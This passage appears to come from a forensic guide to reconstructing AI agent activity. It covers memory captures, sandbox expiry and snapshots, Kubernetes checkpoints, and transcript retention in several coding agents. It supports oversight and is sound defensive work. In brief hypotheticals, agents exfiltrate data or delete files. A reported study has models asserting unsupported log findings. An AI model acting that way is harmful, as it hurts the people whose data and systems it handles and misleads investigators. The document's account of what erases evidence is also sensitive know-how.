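Ordinary memory is a more promising source than accelerator memory because forensic tools can already copy it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* ran ten prompts, some with distinctive keywords, through LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, and captured memory with standard tools, LiME on Linux and WinPmem on Windows.

The published recovery rates cover only what was on disk after a normal shutdown. LM Studio had kept all ten prompts and replies. Ollama had kept the prompts typed at its command line, but no replies. When someone chatted with llama.cpp interactively, the disk held none of the prompts. The study concludes that memory may be the only source in that case. That is reasonable, but the study doesn't report how many prompts the memory captures contained.

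This gap matters more for agents because they send requests through a programming interface, not the command line, and Ollama's history file omits those requests. LM Studio keeps a history of every request it processes, including those from other programs. For an agent that uses LM Studio, this history may be the closest thing to an automatic record of the assembled context.

Ibrahim and colleagues put a unique random code in each prompt, waited for the reply and then searched the server's memory for the code. In three separate runs, each prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies. They also ran twelve users' sessions one after another on the same server and captured its memory at the end. It still held 110 copies of prompts, from 11 of the 12 sessions.

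The server left so many copies because it duplicates the text at nearly every stage, as it reads the request, applies the template and moves the text into larger buffers. It then releases the old buffers without erasing them. Ibrahim and colleagues tried a patched version that erased some of the copies. This reduced recoverable text by 69%, but prompts from 11 of the 12 sessions were still recoverable.

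Running part of the model on a graphics chip made little difference, because the server still prepared the text in ordinary memory. Nine copies were present after one request, and the same nine remained after ten idle seconds. After the server shut down, a search of the memory areas that had belonged to it found none. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the text may still have existed elsewhere in physical memory.

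These results are encouraging for a responder who gets to a running server quickly. But the tests were small, and ten seconds is short compared with the hours that may pass before anyone notices an incident. A busy agent that sends 100,000 tokens at a time would probably overwrite its old requests much sooner.

### Host memory when the model is remote

When a provider runs the model, the host has no weights and no KV cache. The harness still builds each request and reads each reply, so most of the text is encrypted only in transit and passes through the host's memory in readable form.

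Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) were the first to look for the context window after the agents had stopped, in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*. AutoGen lets several agents work on a task by exchanging messages. The researchers ran it on a Windows virtual machine with a model hosted by OpenAI and gave it three tasks: writing code to count prime numbers, drafting an insurance advertisement and giving examples of C++ code that might crash a program. Each time, they waited until the agents had exchanged three messages, then forced the program to quit and took a snapshot of the machine.

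The version of AutoGen that Walker and colleagues used had no logging, so the conversation might exist only in memory. The memory snapshots sometimes contained the model's replies, but what they captured varied from task to task. The disk contained evidence that AutoGen had been installed and a script with the user's first instruction. The network recording showed connections to OpenAI, but encryption hid the messages. Gruber and Hilgert later credited the study with finding logs and communication traces that allow investigators to reconstruct what agents did. Walker and colleagues were more modest, concluding that apart from particular traces in memory, they found little to link an output to the machine that produced it.

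Satter and colleagues got much better results in 2026 with Codex and with GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, both of which used remote models. They searched only for the messages that an agent exchanges with its tools over MCP, not the whole conversation. These messages are easier to find because they have a fixed format. Their program, MCPRecon, looks for words characteristic of the protocol and extracts the text around them. It then checks that the result is a valid message and uses the ID numbers to match each request with its reply.

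Satter and colleagues tested six combinations of agent and tool server, with three prompts for each. They recovered the tool messages for all 18 prompts when they ran the combinations separately, but for only 12 when they ran everything on one machine before copying its memory. Later activity had probably overwritten some messages and left only fragments of others. They warn that a missing message doesn't show that the agent never made the call.

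Timing probably explains much of the difference in outcomes. Satter and colleagues searched the memory of agents that were still running, whereas Walker and colleagues searched after forcing AutoGen to quit. When a process ends, the operating system can give its memory to other programs, so how much remains depends partly on chance. The two studies also used different software and search methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results before and after shutdown also suggest that timing matters.

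MCPRecon recovers tool descriptions, which OpenClaw's transcript lacks, along with the inputs and outputs of each call. It doesn't look for the system prompt or the user's messages, though ordinary text searches might find parts of them. MCP messages don't have to include a timestamp, so investigators may have to infer their order from the ID numbers, which some programs don't assign in sequence.

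### What the model provider may still hold

The provider's server is the one place where the complete context must have existed. With Codex, that context includes the system message that OpenAI controls and the full reasoning, neither of which the customer can read. The provider also has the model's exact weights, so while the cache survives, it has everything Luo and colleagues' method requires. In practice, a provider that wanted a record would log the text.

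How long a provider keeps such logs depends on the product, the account's settings and the contract, so AI Investigations' estimate of 30 days or less is a rough guide. The provider may have no logs for a customer with zero data retention. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation each time partly to support these customers. This is good for privacy, but no record will exist unless the customer keeps one.

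Customers can look up most of this beforehand. *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (Forensic Focus, 2026) reported that Frontier Forensics had published a guide to the evidence that AI platforms leave, beginning with ChatGPT Workspace and the OpenAI API. It covers what each platform logs, which logs the customer must turn on before an incident and how soon the data expires. Guides to Claude, Gemini and Copilot were due to follow.

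A customer who asks a provider for evidence after an incident should be specific. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no standard procedure exists for providers to disclose such evidence. Asking for "the chat logs" may return only the messages already in the customer's transcript. It would be better to ask for each model request as the server assembled it, including any instructions the server added, along with the model's full reasoning and exact version.

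## What is lost when a sandbox shuts down?

By default, shutting down a sandbox destroys almost everything inside it: the agent's working files, whatever it installed or downloaded, and the memory of every program it was running. What survives is mostly what someone copied out beforehand and what other systems recorded from the outside. This is a serious loss because the assembled context shows what the model read, while the sandbox shows what its commands actually did. (An agent that runs directly on a user's computer works on an ordinary disk, where files tend to last much longer.)

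### How sandboxes are built

Many sandboxes are containers, which are groups of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. A container starts from an image, a read-only set of files that includes the agent's tools, with an empty, writable layer on top. When the agent edits a file, the changed copy goes into this layer. Stopping the container ends its processes, and removing it deletes the writable layer. A stopped container may therefore still have its files, but platforms often remove containers as soon as they stop. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, even an automatic restart gives a container a new writable layer.

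Other sandboxes are microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own operating-system kernel. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform for running agents, gives every session its own microVM. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, AgentCore terminates the microVM when the session ends and wipes its memory so that no data can leak into another customer's session. AWS's *Session management* describes the same process for AgentCore's separate tools. Responders therefore shouldn't count on finding leftover data after a session ends.

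A product's term for its sandbox doesn't always tell you which kind it is. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* defines a "container" as a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

Either kind can include an in-memory file system, which looks like an ordinary folder but keeps its files in memory. Linux systems often use one for temporary files. These files disappear when the sandbox stops, even if the platform keeps the disk.

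### What disappears, and what the transcript can replace

Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026), in *CUSTOS*, propose a system for preserving evidence during automated responses to attacks. They list memory, command history, caches, active connections and encryption keys among the things that an automated shutdown can put out of reach. How much each loss hurts an agent investigation depends on whether the transcript contains a substitute:

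- Scratchpad files: if the model wrote its notes with a file-editing tool, the transcript should contain the text. If a script wrote them, the transcript may contain only the script.
- Shell history: this is usually a small loss. Shells normally save a history only for interactive sessions, and a harness often runs each command separately, so the history may be empty anyway. The transcript lists those commands, but not the ones that ran inside a script.
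- Installed packages: investigators can often reinstall the same version. They can't if the publisher has withdrawn it, which is likely if the package was malicious.
- Running processes: an agent may have started a server or a loop that kept working after the model's last message. The transcript shows the start but not what happened next.
- Open connections: these show which outside machines the sandbox was communicating with at that moment.
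- Downloaded content: a web page or code repository may have changed since the agent fetched it.

Some newer tools keep more of this material out of the transcript. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude can filter web search results inside the sandbox before they reach the context window. If the filter removed a warning from a page, investigators would need the unfiltered page to know. Code in the sandbox can also call other tools by itself, and the intermediate results may exist only as variables in the running Python program.

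### How long six services keep a sandbox

The table gives the limits that six hosted services documented in late 2026. The AgentCore limits come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* and *StartCodeInterpreterSession*. E2B rents sandboxes to developers who build agents.

| Service | Idle timeout | Maximum lifetime | What the service erases | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
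| OpenAI Code Interpreter | 20 minutes | None given | All files and memory; some metadata stays visible | Extend by using the container; download files |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox (Agents API) | 1 hour without activity or keep-alive signals | None given | Everything except published output files | Download files; the timeout is fixed |
| Anthropic code execution | About 5 minutes, after which the service saves the container | 30 days from creation | The container becomes unusable; Anthropic keeps its data for up to 30 days | Restore by sending a request with the container's ID |
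| AWS AgentCore Runtime | 15 minutes by default | 8 hours by default; up to 14 days on some machines | Memory and disk, except session storage set up beforehand | Set both limits; keep an idle session active |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | None; it stops on schedule even if busy | 15 minutes by default, 8 hours at most | The microVM and its memory | Set the lifetime when starting the session |
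| E2B | 5 minutes by default, from creation or the last reset | 1 or 24 hours without a pause, depending on the plan | Everything, unless the customer chose pausing instead | Extend, pause or take a snapshot |

Suppose an agent finishes a harmful task at 14:00 and a responder starts work at 14:40. With default settings, four of the six sandboxes would already be gone. The OpenAI-hosted sandbox would probably still exist, and the responder could restore the Anthropic container.

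These figures are limits, and a sandbox may not last that long in practice. A harness can delete a sandbox as soon as a task ends, and OpenAI encourages customers to do this in the instructions for its hosted sandboxes. There may also be undocumented limits. In *"Container is expired" error in OpenAI Responses API Stream*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported checking on Code Interpreter containers regularly to keep them alive, but said they still expired after about 24 hours.

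Responders can use the same trick after an incident. OpenAI resets the 20-minute clock whenever a customer performs any operation on the container, including retrieving its details. A responder can run a script that retrieves them every few minutes while someone else downloads the files. This doesn't work on AgentCore's code interpreter, whose clock runs regardless of activity. On AgentCore Runtime, activity resets the idle timer but not the maximum lifetime.

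### Getting files out of a hosted sandbox

OpenAI lets customers list and download a container's files directly. AgentCore Runtime lets them run shell commands in a live session without involving the model. With Anthropic's tool, customers have to ask Claude to copy files into an output folder. Claude's response includes the commands it ran, so a responder can check what it copied, but each command changes the sandbox a little.

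To restore an Anthropic container, the responder also needs its ID. The service returns the ID with each response but outside the messages, so a harness that saves only the messages may not keep it. The expiry time returned with the ID is a shorter, rolling value that doesn't show the 30-day limit, so a responder who trusted it might give up on a container that still existed.

Most files that these services export automatically are finished work. Anthropic returns files from the output folder and leaves everything else in the container. OpenAI publishes files from an outputs folder when the agent completes a turn, and keeps them available after the sandbox expires. An agent's notes, failed attempts and downloads would usually be outside these folders. If a responder interrupts the agent mid-turn, OpenAI may not have published the latest outputs either.

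AgentCore can preserve more if the customer has set up session storage, a folder that outlasts the microVM. AWS announced it as a preview, with up to 1 GB per session, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026). Without session storage, an old session ID still works, but AgentCore starts a new microVM with a clean disk. A responder could mistake that disk for the agent's original workspace and conclude that the agent had left no files.

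Even with session storage, routine repairs can delete the evidence. According to AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)*, AgentCore resets the folder if nobody uses the session for 14 days or if the customer updates the agent's version. A team that patches a faulty agent could therefore wipe the files that would explain the fault. Customers also change an existing agent's timeouts through an update, so it would be safer to copy the folder before changing any settings.

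### Pauses and snapshots

Copying files preserves only what a responder thought to copy. Snapshots preserve more, but each kind has gaps.

| Method | What it keeps | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk snapshot | Files on the captured disk | Memory, processes, in-memory files | A platform that offers it |
| Full snapshot or pause | Disk, memory and running processes | Outside connections; state on other machines | The same, plus time to save the memory |
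| Kubernetes container checkpoint | One container's memory and changed files | Other containers; GPU state in many cases | Administrator access to the machine |
| Google pod snapshot | Memory and temporary storage of a whole pod | Persistent storage; outside connections | Storage and permissions set up beforehand |

E2B is the only service in the earlier table that documents a pause the customer can trigger. E2B estimates that pausing takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, so an 8 GiB sandbox would take roughly half a minute. Pausing disconnects everyone outside the sandbox, so a responder should record the open connections first. By default, E2B keeps a paused sandbox until someone deletes it.

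E2B can reject a pause request if it is still finishing the sandbox's previous snapshot. The sandbox keeps running, and the responder can try again. If an automatic pause keeps failing for about two minutes, E2B saves the disk and discards the memory. A responder who finds a paused sandbox should therefore check E2B's event log, which shows whether the pause saved memory or only files.

*DeltaBox* (2026), which proposes a faster way to save and restore agent sandboxes, measured about 1.07 seconds for a full E2B checkpoint. It also explains why some other tools capture only part of the state. Tools that save only files, such as Git, lose the memory of running programs. Tools that save only memory need a separate snapshot of the disk, and if the agent keeps working between the two captures, the memory may refer to files that the disk snapshot doesn't contain.

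A sandbox restored from a full snapshot resumes its programs where they stopped, so an agent that was deleting files may go on deleting them. Investigators should cut off the sandbox's network access and credentials before restoring it. They can still experiment, because one E2B snapshot can start several sandboxes, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes. The same paper warns that a checkpoint doesn't restore external state. For example, going back to an earlier snapshot doesn't bring back an email that the agent deleted on a mail server.

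Restoring a disk-only snapshot restarts the machine and runs its startup programs, which may alter files. According to E2B, the restart can also install a newer version of E2B's software in the sandbox.

Some developers want frequent snapshots so they can undo an agent's mistakes. *Planarian* (2026) routes an agent's tool calls through software that can save, roll back or copy the sandbox, including its processes and files. Such a system could also give investigators a series of earlier states with no extra effort. But someone who rolls back an agent after an incident should save the faulty state first, because the rollback may discard it.

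### Checkpointing a container in Kubernetes

Organisations that run their own sandboxes on Kubernetes have a tool designed for investigations. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design document for the feature, proposed copying a running container without stopping it or alerting an attacker inside. The process has four steps:

1. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each machine. The request names the container and its pod, a group of one or more containers that run together.
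2. The kubelet passes the request to the container software, which calls CRIU, a tool for saving and restoring running Linux processes.
3. CRIU saves the container's memory, and the container software adds every file that differs from the original image.
4. The kubelet stores the result as an archive on the machine's own disk, from which the administrator should copy it elsewhere.

Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists checkpointing as enabled by default since version 1.30 and warns that a checkpoint archive typically contains everything that was in memory, including private data and possibly encryption keys. For an agent, that would also include any access tokens in use, so the archive needs the same protection as a password file.

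Investigators can examine the archive without restarting the agent. CRIU's *Kubernetes* demonstrates checkpointctl, a program that lists the processes and their open files and searches process memory for a word or pattern. If the harness ran in the same container, the search might find parts of prompts or tool messages, much as Satter and colleagues did in ordinary memory captures. The demonstration used a tiny container that only counted, and its archive was 307 KiB, but an agent's archive could easily be several gigabytes.

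The main obstacle is access, because the kubelet usually accepts these requests only from administrators, and only on the machine itself. Customers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's code tools have no such access, and customers of managed Kubernetes may not either. Synacktiv's *AWS EKS forensics* compares three ways of running Kubernetes on Amazon's EKS service. In the standard set-up, responders can log in to the machines. In Auto Mode, they have to start a privileged debugging pod, and AWS replaces each machine within 21 days. With Fargate, they have no access to the machine at all. Synacktiv therefore recommends first finding out which set-up is in use.

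Checkpointing also has limits. It handles one container at a time, so if the harness and the sandbox are separate containers in the same pod, the copies will be from slightly different moments. It can fail if the container uses a GPU, although CRIU has a plugin for AMD GPUs. It takes longer when there is more memory to save, and the default time limit is two minutes.

Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) proposes checkpointing a whole pod at once, initially as an experimental feature. The containers freeze while the system copies them, which solves the timing problem. The first version excludes shared storage, attached devices and sessions used to run commands from outside. The last exclusion could cause problems for agents, because a harness may use such sessions to run commands in the sandbox.

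Google offers snapshots of whole pods, mainly to help slow programs start faster. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* lists memory, the container's files and in-memory file systems among their contents, which can also include GPU state. But the pods must already be running in Google's more isolated GKE Sandbox, and new permissions can take time to take effect. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* applies the method to Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, and uploads the captured state to a storage bucket. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* describes the project's standard sandboxes as otherwise ephemeral.

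### Whether the capture finishes in time

A capture is useless if the sandbox disappears before the capture finishes. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested this with real containers that held a planted piece of evidence. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials when they started the capture and an immediate kill command together, and saved it in all 1,000 when they held back the kill command until the capture was complete. Waiting delayed the shutdown by only 0.14 seconds, and the capture produced about 10 MB of data per event. A sandbox with gigabytes of memory would take longer to capture, but the capture would still need to finish before the shutdown.

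In another test, snapshots taken at regular intervals recovered long-lasting evidence in all 200 trials but missed a short-lived item that appeared and vanished between snapshots. Taking snapshots every two seconds also suspended the program for about 5% of the time. Regular snapshots would probably save an agent's scratchpad but could easily miss a script that the agent downloaded, ran and deleted within a second.

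Holding back the kill command works only when defenders control the shutdown. Srinivasan and Paramadilok found that a program could destroy itself before its state was captured. An agent that deletes its temporary files as part of its normal work would pose the same problem.

### Traces outside the sandbox

After a sandbox shuts down, the system that managed it may still have records, but some of those are soon lost too. Khan (2026), in *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes*, found that Kubernetes keeps its events, such as decisions about where to run a pod, for an hour by default. It also keeps only the latest record of how a container ended. In Khan's tests, repeated crashes overwrote this record within about 90 seconds.

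Monitoring tools can miss a sandbox entirely. Khan ran a pod for six seconds and found no data about it in Prometheus, a monitoring tool that was collecting measurements every 15 seconds. An agent's sandbox may well last no longer than that if it runs only one short script. Khan also points out that Kubernetes discards the details of a debugging session soon after it ends, so responders who use such a session to collect evidence should keep their own notes of what they did.

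Kubernetes can also keep an audit log, which records requests to the system that manages the containers. Synacktiv found that EKS leaves this log off by default. *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes how the Kubo team, which works on a commercial Kubernetes platform, checked its audit log after an agent appeared to have changed something in a cluster. The log showed which account had made a request and when, but not what the request contained. Several agent tasks also shared one account, so the team couldn't tell which task had made a request.

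More detailed logging and a separate account for each agent would fix both problems, but only for future incidents. Even a complete audit log wouldn't record why the agent made a request. It also wouldn't include most of what happens inside a sandbox, since editing a file or running a script there doesn't involve a request to Kubernetes.

Network flow records show which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. Encryption usually hides the content. Addresses also change as sandboxes start and shut down, so investigators need a separate record of which sandbox had which address at the time.

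Customers of hosted sandboxes may not have flow records, but the network settings can help show which outside servers the code could have contacted. Anthropic's code execution container has no internet access, so code running there couldn't have contacted an outside server directly. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow outbound connections by default, but a customer can block them or restrict them to a list of sites. An investigator should save these settings along with the files.

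Files the agent delivered can last longest, because Anthropic keeps files exported from its sandbox until someone deletes them. When a customer downloads an image, audio or video file in a supported format, Anthropic adds a signed label with a timestamp. The label can help show where the file came from, but it doesn't identify the customer or the request. Adding it also changes the file's checksum, a short code that investigators use to verify that two copies are identical. A mismatch between the downloaded file and the sandbox copy therefore doesn't by itself indicate tampering.

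In a hypothetical case, an agent with access to a company's customer database downloads a script from a public repository and runs it. The transcript contains both commands and the script's only output, the word "done". Flow records show that the sandbox sent 40 MB to a file-sharing site a minute later. By the time anyone investigates, the sandbox has expired and the repository's owner has replaced the script. The company knows where the data went and which command probably sent it, but can't establish whose records were in those 40 MB or whether the script the agent ran was malicious or just badly written.

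## Which files does an agent leave on disk, and how long do they stay?

An agent that runs on its user's computer leaves transcripts, settings, credentials and notes as ordinary files. Transcripts often last about a month before the agent's software deletes them, but some smaller records last only an hour or a day. Reopening the agent can trigger the deletion, so responders should copy the files first.

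### What OpenClaw leaves behind

Gruber and Hilgert identified the files OpenClaw creates by comparing copies of a disk. They installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, set it up and gave it requests, among other actions. After each action, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous one to find every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining changes against the text they had entered. They also read OpenClaw's source code, which contains deletion rules that a short experiment might never trigger.

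Nearly all the files are in `.openclaw`, a hidden folder in the user's home directory, but the runtime logs are in `/tmp/openclaw`. A responder who copies only the hidden folder will miss the logs.

| File | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime logs | When tool calls started and ended; which tools the model had; connections to messaging apps | 24 hours, then OpenClaw deletes them at its next check |
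| Register of subagent runs | Which helper agents the main agent started, when and for what task | Until the run ends or, by default, 60 minutes after it was created, depending on the settings |
| Transcript of a deleted session | The whole conversation and its tool calls | OpenClaw renames the file and leaves it in place |
| Earlier configurations | The agent's past settings, model and permissions | OpenClaw keeps them as numbered backups |
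| First-run instructions | What the agent read when it was new | The agent deletes them after setup |

Deleted transcripts are easy to recover. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the session index but keeps the transcript file, adding the word "deleted" and the time of deletion to the file's name. The conversation is still readable, but an investigator who checks only the index won't find it.

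The register of subagent runs is easier to lose. A subagent, which the main agent starts to do part of a task, has its own transcript, and this often stays on disk after the register entry is gone. The instructions in that transcript are labeled "user" even though the main agent wrote them, so an investigator who doesn't know this could attribute them to a person. The investigator can correct this mistake by checking the main agent's transcript, which records the tool call that started the subagent and the subagent's session ID.

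### Why restarting the agent can destroy evidence

OpenClaw checks for expired logs only at launch and when someone changes the logging settings, so an agent that runs uninterrupted for a week can build up a week of logs. The next restart deletes most of them.

Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person on Monday, and the agent's owner notices on Thursday. If OpenClaw has been running since Sunday, Monday's log is still there. But restarting the agent to see whether the problem happens again deletes the log before the agent does anything. Turning on more detailed logging, a natural first step in troubleshooting, would also delete it. Rebooting the computer is riskier still, because many systems clear their temporary files at startup, regardless of age.

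A restart can erase the logs but leaves the transcript. The logs record tool calls separately, with ID numbers that match those in the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert point out that if a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. The logs can also list the tools available to the model at the start of a run, which is useful because the transcript doesn't preserve the full tool descriptions.

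### Rebuilding a past context from files

Gruber and Hilgert describe several ways to approximate a past context even if the instruction files have changed since. They fit together roughly as follows:

1. Find the conversation in the session index, which gives the name of its transcript and the model in use. The transcript records any change of model during the session, and it marks each point where compaction replaced older messages.
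2. Choose the most recent configuration backup from before the incident. Each backup includes the time of its last change, so this gives the approximate settings at that moment.
3. Rebuild earlier versions of the instruction and memory files. When the agent reads, writes or edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the operation and the text involved.
4. Look in the session index for a list of the files that OpenClaw inserted into the system prompt. It gives each file's name, location and number of inserted characters.
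5. Look in the runtime logs for the available tools. These entries don't name the session, so investigators have to match them by time.

The third step fails if someone edits a file without using the agent. Suppose the agent reads an instruction file at 9:00 and adds a line to it at 11:00. At 13:00 its owner opens the file in a text editor and adds "Act without asking me". The agent deletes an important folder at 14:00, and the owner removes the line at 16:00. The next day, an investigator rebuilds the 11:00 version from the transcript and finds that it matches the file on disk. The line that probably caused the deletion is missing from both versions, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that the file never changed. The file's modification time, 16:00, shows only that someone saved it after the incident.

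The character count from step 4 could expose the problem. If OpenClaw inserted 22 more characters at 14:00 than the rebuilt file contains (21 for the added sentence and one for a line break), the investigator knows that text is missing, but not what it said. However, Gruber and Hilgert found this list unreliable. It can be absent, or describe only the session's latest state rather than its state at the time of the incident.

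The same problem could arise in Summer Yue's case. If she removed the "be proactive" lines in a text editor, the transcript wouldn't show which lines she removed or when.

Repeating a request is a poor way to test a reconstruction because the agent may leave different files each time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that the agent carries out periodically. Settings, credential files and the folder layout were the same in each run, but the model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. An investigator looking for a reminder should check both the job list and `HEARTBEAT.md`, since an empty job list doesn't prove that nobody asked for one.

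Gruber and Hilgert examined only files on disk, so they didn't capture memory or network traffic. They used one operating system and a limited set of actions, and they left out OpenClaw's companion devices. They also didn't test how the files persist over long periods. The 24-hour and 60-minute limits therefore reflect how OpenClaw's code was set, and a machine in daily use may lose files sooner for other reasons.

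### What has changed in OpenClaw since

Gruber and Hilgert called OpenClaw a fast-moving target, and by October 2026 it stored transcripts in a database instead of separate files. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, the default age limit for sessions is 30 days. When ordinary conversations reach that limit, OpenClaw archives them and keeps their transcripts, but it can delete automated sessions, such as those of subagents.

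Scheduled jobs have shorter limits. When a job runs in its own session, OpenClaw removes that session after 24 hours by default, although it may archive the transcript. OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for seven days. If an agent does something harmful in a job on Friday night, the session may be gone by Monday morning.

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript as a compressed archive with no age limit. But once an agent exceeds its storage budget, 10 GB by default, OpenClaw may delete that agent's oldest archives. A responder who leaves a busy agent running could therefore lose the transcript of a deleted session.

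If an administrator has set an age limit for these archives, OpenClaw applies it at startup and then once a minute. Avoiding a restart protected old runtime logs in the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, but it doesn't protect an archive that is about to expire, so the responder has to copy the archive or change the setting.

A responder who copies only the main database file could miss the latest messages, because OpenClaw writes recent changes to a second file beside it before merging them. If the user connects to an OpenClaw installation on another machine, the database is on that machine, according to OpenClaw's session management guide, and the user's own computer won't show its current state.

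When OpenClaw moves old transcripts into the database during an upgrade, it keeps the original files in a separate archive that doesn't expire automatically. These files may contain conversations that have since disappeared from the database.

### How long coding agents keep their transcripts

Coding agents also store transcripts in the user's home directory (`~` in the table). The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, the Gemini CLI entries from Google's *Session management* guide, and the Codex entry from an independent guide, *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026).

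| Agent | Where it keeps transcripts | Default deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/`, with a folder for each project | After 30 days |
| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions/`, with folders for each date | None in the guide's list of stages, which ends with archiving and restoring |
| Gemini CLI | `~/.gemini/tmp/`, in a `chats` folder for each project | After 30 days |

A 30-day retention limit is long enough when the owner watches the agent delete a mailbox, but too short if a company discovers a data leak in a quarterly audit. Users may not know about the limit. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period*, tsukuboshi (2026) describes looking for Claude Code conversations more than a month old and finding that they had disappeared.

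Claude Code runs its clean-up when it starts, according to tsukuboshi. As with OpenClaw's logs, someone who opens the program on day 31 to look up an old conversation may delete it. It's safer to copy the `projects` folder with ordinary file tools before opening Claude Code.

Some transcripts stay on disk past the limit. Anthropic says that Claude Code normally keeps transcripts from its desktop app and from Cowork, another Anthropic product, at any age. Claude Code also pauses the clean-up if it can't safely work out the retention period, for example because a settings file is damaged. But an organisation can cut the limit to one day, and a user can stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. A responder who finds an empty folder should check the settings before assuming that someone deleted the evidence.

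Claude Code can give each session a scratchpad folder, which it deletes together with the transcript. But the folder is in the system's temporary storage, so restarting the computer may clear it weeks earlier. Claude Code also keeps a small file for each running session. If a crash leaves this file behind, it can help show that the session crashed, but Claude Code deletes it the next time it starts.

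When Gemini CLI removes a session, it also removes the session's plans, task lists, tool outputs and activity logs, so an investigator can't use one of these records to replace another. An administrator can also limit the number of sessions kept, so after a week of heavy use, Gemini CLI might delete a transcript long before it is 30 days old. By default, though, automatic clean-up never removes a session less than a day old.

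Deliberate deletion can be less thorough. Claude Code's `purge` command removes a project's transcripts, memory and debugging files, but leaves the scratchpad, some backups and any heap snapshots, which are copies of the program's working memory that a user can save with a command. Anthropic warns that these snapshots contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held, and that the automatic clean-up doesn't remove them either. Few users will have made one, but it's worth searching for one.

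OpenAI may have a second copy of a Codex user's chats. According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, a deleted chat leaves the user's history immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. A responder who learns of such a deletion should contact OpenAI the same day, since the permanent deletion may happen well before the 30 days are up.

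Codex can also send records of its activity to a separate logging server, where they would survive the loss of the computer. This is off by default, and the records omit the text of users' prompts unless someone turns that on too, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Codex sends the records in batches and sends any remaining ones when it shuts down, so a forced stop could lose the last few.

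### Reading a transcript without misreading it

Claude Code's transcripts can be more complete than OpenClaw's. According to Anthropic, they can include the system prompt, tool definitions, request settings and instruction files, which would fill several gaps in the reconstruction above. They are unencrypted and contain any passwords the agent prints or keys it reads from a file, so anyone who copies a transcript should protect it.

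Resuming a session to ask the agent what happened is a poor way to examine it, because the new messages go into the same transcript as the evidence unless the user makes a separate branch. The agent also answers from a different context, because a resumed session loads the current settings files, doesn't restore every option from the original launch, and leaves out messages that compaction has summarised.

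Counting events in a transcript can also mislead. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written entirely by Claude, found many duplicates in Claude Code's transcripts because the program writes earlier events again each time it compacts a session. An investigator who finds a delete command three times might wrongly conclude that the agent ran it three times. Each event has a unique ID, so the duplicates are easy to remove if the IDs are still there.

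The same study found that some apparent mistakes were deliberate. Claude sometimes broke working code to confirm that a test would catch the fault, then restored the code. The test results looked identical to those of a real bug, and only Claude's accompanying text showed the difference, so commands and results alone can give the wrong impression of what an agent was trying to do.

### Why identifier tables belong with the transcript

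An agent's own explanation can help an investigator only if the investigator can still tell what it refers to. Suppose an agent pays a bill and notes that it relied on "in-3". Without the table showing that "in-3" is the bill, the investigator has to guess what the agent relied on, and could easily mistake a plausible guess for a finding.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often language models make this mistake when they analyse agent logs. The researchers used saved runs from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents work with simulated accounts. Before each tool call, the agents had been asked to explain the action and list the labels of the inputs behind it. The researchers selected 96 runs, of which 64 suited the test. From each, they picked one action and one value, such as the account number that received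 a payment.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the logs and answered three questions. Did the value appear in the user's request? Which earlier records contained it? Which of those records had the agent cited? The answer to the last question is the overlap between two sets:

cited sources = (earlier records that contain the value) ∩ (records that the agent's labels refer to)

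Finding the first set requires only a text search. Finding the second requires the table that links labels to records, and the researchers removed that table in some versions of the logs. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the last question without it, so the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. The models mostly answered anyway:

| Response without the table | Sonnet | Luna |
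|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Unsupported answer that matched the full record | 22 | 12 |
| Unsupported answer that did not match | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

Sonnet made unsupported assertions in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of them were correct guesses. An investigator who had only these logs couldn't tell the 22 correct answers from the 4 wrong ones. Sonnet had searched for the value without error in all 64 cases, so its skill at finding text didn't show whether its conclusions were reliable.

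In one case, a bill contained an account number, the agent sent money to that account, and its note cited "in-3". Sonnet correctly named the bill as the source both with and without the table, but the answer was a supported finding only when the table was there.

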